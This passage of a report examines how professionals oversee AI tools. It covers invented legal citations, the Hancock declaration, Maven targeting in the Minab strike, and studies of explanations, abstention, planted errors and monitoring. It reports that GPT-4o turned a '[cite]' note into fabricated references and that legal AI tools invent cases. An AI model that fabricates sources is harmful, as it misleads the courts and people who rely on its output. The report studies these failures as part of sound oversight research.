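Professionals who never learned to work without AI could be worse off than those who have lost some practice. An experienced colonoscopist whose attention has slipped can be reminded of how she used to search, but a trainee who has always had growths highlighted on the screen may never have learned to search the rest of the picture.

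### Invented citations in court

The largest public record of missed AI errors comes from documents that lawyers and other people filed in court. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Each is a decision in which a court dealt with material that AI had made up, typically a citation to a case that doesn't exist. Charlotin generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, with some exceptions for unconfirmed allegations.

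Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Of the 50 most recent decisions in the database in early May 2026, 28 concerned people without a lawyer and 18 concerned lawyers. Others involved judges, a prosecutor and an arbitrator. The total of 2,334 therefore greatly overstates how often trained lawyers have failed to catch invented citations.

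The number of cases per quarter seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Some of that decline is probably not real, because Charlotin keeps adding older decisions. His November figures include 1,406 cases from before April 2026, but in early May the whole database held only 1,398. The counts for the most recent quarters are likely to grow in the same way.

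A real decline would be good news, since more people now use AI for legal work. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates had used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't consider invented citations a major problem. If he is right about the cause, lawyers may be no better than before at catching the errors the tools still make.

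The remaining errors may also be harder to find. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) describes a shift from invented cases to false quotations and false statements about real cases. Looking up the citation won't expose these errors, so the database probably misses more of them.

### A misinformation expert's false references

Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communication professor who studies deception, wrote an expert declaration in 2024 for Minnesota's attorney general, who was defending a state law against election deepfakes. The declaration explained how AI-generated videos can mislead people, but it cited two academic articles that don't exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

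Hancock had used GPT-4o to help with the draft. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT ‘hallucinations’ in court statement*, he said he gave the model bullet points to turn into a short paragraph, including "[cite]" as a reminder to himself to add a reference. The model apparently treated the note as an instruction and generated its own references, according to Government Technology.

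The opposing lawyers found the false references. In a court filing, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024), which represented the people challenging the law, called the expert's explanation "self-refuting" because he also claimed to have edited the declaration extensively. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude* of January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota called his explanation plausible and accepted that he had made an innocent mistake. But she refused to consider his testimony or let the attorney general file a corrected version, because citing false references "shatters his credibility with this Court".

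She was particularly troubled that Hancock normally uses reference software to check the citations in his academic articles but hadn't done so for a document he signed under penalty of perjury.

### Did they not know, or did they not check?

Hancock presumably knew that language models invent references, since the court considered him an expert on AI and misinformation. He didn't know that this model would treat his note to himself as a request, which may explain why he wasn't looking for new references in a paragraph based on his own points. He would still have found the false references if he had looked up every reference in the finished declaration.

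The same is true of nearly every invented citation. What a person knows about the tool affects whether she thinks she needs to look a citation up. In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, the first famous case of this kind, a lawyer who had filed citations from ChatGPT told the court he hadn't realised it could make up cases. Many people who represent themselves may still not realise this.

By 2026, ignorance was a weak explanation for why lawyers were still filing citations invented by AI. In February the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, complained that the problem was growing despite news stories, training sessions, scholarly articles and pleas from judges. By then Charlotin had counted 239 cases involving lawyers in the United States. The warnings may have prevented many more cases, but these lawyers had ample opportunity to learn of the problem.

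Three of the 18 lawyers in the May list had reportedly used products made for legal research, two from LexisNexis and one called CoCounsel. These products look up real documents before they answer, which reduces invention but doesn't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found such tools gave false or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time. Some lawyers may have known that ChatGPT invents cases but trusted a legal database to have real ones. They would have been partly ignorant and partly careless.

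The filings mostly show people failing to make a check they could have made. Knowing more about AI would help some of them, but a firm that required someone to open every cited case would catch invented ones whatever its lawyers believed about the tool.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Military targeting shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge human oversight when official findings are secret. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

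The dispute over AI concerns the Maven Smart System, targeting software from the American company Palantir. EconoTimes summarises an investigation by Bloomberg, whose sources included people involved in the military's internal review. They said military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Maven then included it among its recommended targets. They also said some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and specialists in civilian harm hadn't assessed the site.

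Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision. Bloomberg didn't report otherwise, but a person can approve a recommendation without examining the evidence behind it.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Without them, nobody outside the inquiry can say whether officers trusted Maven too much or whether any list with the same outdated record would have led to the same strike.

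If Bloomberg's sources are right, the officers were in a worse position than the hotline workers in Allegheny County. When the score was wrong, the workers could still open records that were correct. An officer who compared Maven's recommendation with the military's own record would have found that they agreed. She would have needed a separate source, such as a recent photograph of the site, and enough time to look at it. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The AI could catch an outdated record only if it checks the record against a separate source.

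## What improves expert oversight, and what must other safeguards do?

The Allegheny hotline workers could correct wrong scores because they had records the software hadn't distorted and time to read them. Most professionals don't have these advantages, so researchers have tried to help them by changing what a tool shows, when it shows it, and what users learn about it beforehand. A good change raises d, the share of the tool's errors that reviewers correct, without raising f, the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly change.

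### Explanations of outputs

An explanation should help an expert reject a wrong output by showing her the bad reason behind it. This works only if checking the reason is easier than doing the task again. The heatmaps in the pneumonia experiment didn't reliably protect clinicians from a biased model.

Written reasons can also persuade people to accept wrong answers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested how explanations affected experienced tutors and novices recruited online as they made tutoring decisions with an AI's help. Written reasoning made participants more likely to accept the AI's correct suggestions but less likely to reject its wrong ones. In most conditions, participants did worse than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though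 the explanations contained errors.

Persuasive explanations can still raise overall accuracy. In the earlier experiment with 46 physicians and a language model, a supporting citation raised acceptance of correct advice by 43 percentage points and of wrong advice by 57. If r is the share of advice that is right, a citation improves decisions when

r × 43 > (1 − r) × 57,

or when more than 57% of the advice is right. If the same rates held for a tool that was right 90% of the time, citations would improve its users' results but make its errors much harder to stop.

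### Judging before seeing the advice

Medicine and aviation have long used routines that interrupt quick judgements, such as checklists and the "diagnostic time-out". *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes how designers of AI tools borrowed the idea. In one version, the user must commit to an answer before the tool shows its own, so she has to examine the evidence herself and can compare the two answers.

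Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this version and others that made people wait for the advice or ask for it, using 199 people recruited online. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People liked them less, though, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

Tests with doctors have been less encouraging. In the heart-sound trial, judging first didn't help participants resist bad advice. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues), the earlier trial with 70 clinicians and a language model, found no significant overall difference between judging before the model and judging after it. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. But the model was right far more often than not, so the trial mostly measured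 how well clinicians used good advice in each order, and it provides little evidence about which order better protects them from bad advice.

The trial also found that when clinicians judged first and gave the model their assessments along with the case, its second opinion tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, but only 3% when the model did. A doctor could easily mistake this repetition for confirmation. Designers can prevent the repetition by having the model record its answer before it receives the clinician's.

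*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) describes a small test in which doctors became more accurate whether they judged first or worked alongside the AI. A team at Duke University recommends that doctors judge first, according to TIME. The team tested FDA-cleared software that looks for swelling and tiny bleeds in the brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease. The software helped expert radiologists find more of these problems, but it often mistook harmless blurs for something dangerous.

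Judging first also lets a hospital monitor its own staff, a benefit these trials didn't measure. If it records each radiologist's answer before and after she sees the tool's, it can calculate d and f for its staff and see whether their unaided accuracy is falling. Judging first takes longer, because she has to read every scan in full.

### Should a tool recommend one option or several?

A tool could also protect an expert's judgement by offering several options, so that she has to choose. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 critical care physicians, who decided how much fluid and blood-pressure medicine to give in up to six difficult sepsis cases. A panel of five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

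The software's recommendations looked better than doctors' actual decisions across 6,928 past patients, but that advantage disappeared in some types of complex cases. The researchers chose complex cases for the experiment, so much of the advice was poor.

| What physicians saw | Optimal decisions | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
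| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. None of the three advice formats led to significantly better results than no advice, so the experiment doesn't show that the software improved treatment.

Physicians who saw a single recommendation often adjusted it instead of accepting or rejecting it. When it was poor, they tended to choose a slightly different dose of fluid or medicine, and these similar treatments were optimal far more often than less similar ones. A few wrote that the AI's advice had made them think harder about the patient. Some physicians who saw several options found the conflicting advice frustrating. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the single recommendation left physicians more attention for the case.

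### Teaching a tool's known failures

A more direct aid is to tell people where the tool fails. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) uses two numbers to decide whether a failure pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the tool's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs per correct output among cases that fit the pattern.

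Suppose the head-scan tool reads 1,000 scans, 100 of them postoperative. With the error rates used earlier, it gets 30 of the postoperative scans wrong and 27 of the other 900. For the lesson "check postoperative scans",

coverage = 30 / (30 + 27) ≈ 53%

error ratio = 30 / 70 ≈ 0.43.

A radiologist who learned this one lesson would know where to look for more than half of the tool's errors. As language models improve, there may be fewer such lessons to teach. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five patterns worth teaching for GPT-3.5, which covered 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o they found only one, which covered 11.2%, so someone who learned it perfectly would have no warning of the other 89%.

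In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), participants had to work out an AI tool's weak spots from examples, and only half described them accurately. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues therefore used software to find the weak spots and describe them in words. Online workers then looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with an AI's help. Those who had lessons on its weak spots were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who had no lessons. The lessons made no difference on exam questions answered with GPT-3.5.

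Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave the warning as people made their decisions. About a third of the 225 online workers saw notes such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" on certain kinds of case. The notes stopped people from accepting wrong answers about two similar woodpeckers. But people who saw the notes did not do significantly better overall in any of the three tasks than people who saw only the AI's answers.

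Stringham and colleagues suspected that such studies measured the wrong thing, because a person can know that a model will fail on a question without being able to answer it. They repeated the exam experiment and asked 20 people to predict when the model would fail. After the lessons, 18 predicted better. But accuracy fell on four subjects, including a drop from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios. The participants seem to have applied lessons to questions the lessons didn't fit. They also saw the same questions before and after the lessons, and there was no untrained group for comparison, so practice may explain some of the gain.

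Professionals might learn more from such lessons, because a radiologist recognises a postoperative scan at a glance and can read it without the tool. None of these experiments tested this, since their participants were online workers, doctoral students and the students' friends.

### Showing uncertainty and withholding advice

A tool can also warn its user by showing how confident it is in each answer. This helps only if the tool is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The user must also combine that confidence sensibly with her own judgment. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, but its advice made them less accurate when those probabilities were uncertain.

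Some designers therefore have the tool abstain when it is likely to be wrong. They usually assume that an expert who gets no advice will do as well as she would without the tool. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians who treated written cases of acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to give each of three treatments, one for each common cause. When the tool was likely to be wrong about a cause, one group saw its prediction and the other saw only the message "the model defers to you".

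| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the advice removed nearly all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The clinicians had acknowledged beforehand that a withheld prediction didn't mean the patient was free of the condition. They may still have read it as a negative prediction, or focused more on the conditions for which they saw a prediction. Jabbour and colleagues warn that, in these patients, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

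Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed treatments 2 percentage points more often than they did without AI, while the others missed them 13 points more often. The researchers didn't test this difference for significance, and the experienced users also differed from the others in age and training. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A tool in a hospital can't do this, so it would sometimes withhold correct predictions and show incorrect ones.

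### Planting known errors in the work

Airport screeners so rarely see a real weapon that a supervisor can't tell from results alone who is paying attention. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag. The screener then gets a message explaining that it was a test and whether she passed. This lets the airport measure vigilance and gives the screener feedback that her job otherwise seldom provides.

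People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The study didn't involve AI, but a tool that is nearly always right creates a similar problem because its errors are also rare.

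A hospital could add archived scans with deliberately wrong outputs to its radiologists' worklist. The share they correct would estimate d, and archived scans with correct outputs would provide an estimate of f. Judging one person takes many scans. If a radiologist corrects 8 of 10 planted errors, her true rate could be from about 44% to 97%. If a department corrects 80 of 100, the range narrows to between about 71% and 87%.

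The hospital would have to keep every planted output out of real patients' records, and reading the extra scans would take time. The hospital also can't plant a kind of error that nobody has discovered yet.

### Testing the tool where it will be used

All of these aids depend on someone knowing where the tool fails, which one person can rarely find out alone. A hospital can start testing the tool before buying it, by running it on archived scans for which surgery or follow-up later established the diagnosis. This shows which kinds of scans the tool reads reliably with the hospital's own scanners and patients. If the tool misreads 60 of 200 postoperative scans, the hospital can estimate the tool's error rate on such scans at 30%, give or take about six percentage points. A radiologist might need six months to see that many, and she wouldn't learn the right answer for all of them.

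The test still needs radiologists to identify which kinds of scan should be counted separately, settle what a disputed scan shows, and say which errors would have hurt a patient.

The hospital should also test its clinicians with the tool, because their results can differ greatly from what the software's accuracy suggests. A test of the sepsis software alone would have predicted optimal treatment in 32% of the difficult cases, but physicians who saw its recommendation chose the optimal treatment in 56%. Under the usual assumption, 62% of clinicians' decisions with the abstaining tool would have been correct, but the actual figure was 55%.

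### Pooled monitoring and incident reports

Local testing can't reveal what will change later. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% takes 800 scans, which one radiologist would read in eight weeks and 20 radiologists together would read in two working days. If the rise affects only postoperative scans, one radiologist would need about a year and a half to read enough of them, and the group of 20 would need four weeks.

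The hospital still has to find out which outputs were wrong, and if it counts only the errors that radiologists notice, it will miss the ones they accept. Radiologists can find those by rereading a random sample of scans without seeing the tool's output. At five minutes each, 800 scans take about 67 hours. The hospital can more easily track how often the tool raises a flag or how often doctors override it. A change in either rate can prompt a closer look, but it can also result from a change in the patients.

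Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that effective oversight depends on relationships between people as well as on a user's relationship with a tool. Professionals can help developers choose data and monitor models, and they learn from disagreeing with one another. Banks worries that a tool that always sounds certain may discourage professionals from asking a colleague.

Incident reports can reveal failures too rare for one hospital to recognise as a pattern. If users reported only one in 20 of the 2,200 dangerous failures a year in the earlier example, the developer would still get about 110 reports. It could see what the cases had in common, but it couldn't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many failures went unreported.

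The American rules for medical devices, which cover the head-scan tool, are an example of such a system. If a device may have caused or contributed to a death, the hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. For such a serious injury, it must tell the manufacturer by the same deadline. The manufacturer must report these deaths and injuries to the FDA, usually within 30 days, along with any malfunction that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again.

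Hospitals may report malfunctions that hurt nobody, but they don't have to. A radiologist who catches a dangerous miss by the tool in time could therefore have useful information and no legal duty to report it. Reporting also depends on her recognising that the tool contributed to an error. If she and the tool both miss a bleed, the hospital may record it as an ordinary human mistake.

### Frozen versions and independent audits

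A hospital's contract can require the provider to keep the version of a tool fixed, give notice of any change and leave the old version available for a while, so that its radiologists' knowledge of the tool doesn't go out of date. Before switching, the hospital can run the new version on the same archived scans and update what it tells its radiologists. The radiologists have to say which differences matter, because a new version can be better on average but worse on the scans they find hardest.

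Since 2022, American law has let device makers agree on some changes with the FDA in advance. The maker has to submit a plan describing the intended changes, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application each time. Advance agreement helps the regulator keep track of changes, but a radiologist benefits only if someone tells her what changed. Keeping a tool at one version preserves its known faults, and its performance can still drift with new scanners or different patients.

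Professionals get most of their information about a tool from the company that sells it. Independent audits can correct that information, as outside tests did for Epic's first sepsis model. Auditors need clinicians to decide what counts as success, such as whether an alert is useful if it comes after treatment has started. They also need access to the version customers use, and their findings apply only to that version.

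### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed tools?

Policymakers often rely on human reviewers instead. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require.

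Green argues that this makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective. A promise of human review makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to stop it. He would instead require the agency to justify using the tool at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could adopt the tool only after approval.

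The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named the blame problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, even if she had little control over what it did. One of Elish's examples is the Air France crash of 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and left the crew to fly by hand in a confusing situation. A radiologist could be in a similar position if her hospital requires her to sign every report but doesn't give her time to read the scans or tell her where the software fails.

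Defenders of human oversight reply that monitoring can't replace what a professional does in an individual case. The Allegheny workers opened records that the software had misread, long before anyone found the fault. A patient can tell a doctor that the record is wrong and ask her to reconsider, but monitoring monthly error rates doesn't give him that chance. Someone must also be accountable for the decision, and people may trust an institution less if no identifiable person is.

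These are good reasons to keep professionals involved, but they don't show that professionals will catch a tool's errors, which Green wants institutions to prove. The experiments support this demand, because results vary so much with the task and the design that a hospital can't assume its own staff will do well. The argument from responsibility also depends on meeting Green's condition. Sterz and colleagues' account of moral responsibility implies that an institution can't fairly pass responsibility to an overseer if it withholds knowledge and control from her.

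Demanding proof could deprive patients of a good tool while they wait, and nobody asks for the same proof that existing practice is safe. The Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening needed more than 100,000 women, and a small clinic couldn't run a trial anywhere near that size. A clinic could instead combine the developer's results from other hospitals with a modest local test and some planted errors. Green wrote about government agencies, which can deny people benefits or liberty. The case for public approval is weaker for a tool that reorders a radiologist's worklist.

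### Who should watch what for a head-scan tool?

For software that searches head scans for bleeding, a reasonable division of the work would look like this:

| | What to watch | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | The scan in front of her, above all if it is postoperative or the symptoms don't fit the output | Override the tool, and report surprising errors even when nobody was hurt |
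| Hospital | Errors by scanner and type of patient, a reread sample of unflagged scans, and results on planted errors | Change the reading rules, warn staff, refuse an update or switch the tool off |
| Developer | Errors and complaints from all its customers, and every change to the software | Publish known weaknesses, give notice of changes, and fix or withdraw a faulty version |
| Regulator | Incident reports across hospitals and products, and whether outside tests match the developer's figures | Order an audit, restrict the tool's use or remove it from the market |

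The radiologist has the narrowest role, but only she sees the patient's scan in time to help. She doesn't have to estimate the tool's error rate or notice that its performance has drifted. The hospital must tell her which scans to read with special care and give her time to do it.

Suppose an update makes the tool miss more small bleeds, so that 4% of unflagged scans contain one instead of 2%. By the formula used earlier for detecting a decline, someone has to reread about 390 unflagged scans to have an 80% chance of noticing. A hospital that rereads 100 a month would need about four months. If 50 hospitals did the same and sent their results to the developer, the developer would have enough scans in less than three days. A hospital could also catch the problem before installing the update by testing it on archived scans. If the archive holds 200 scans with known bleeds and the old version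 missed 20 of them, the hospital could see the same afternoon that the new version missed 40.
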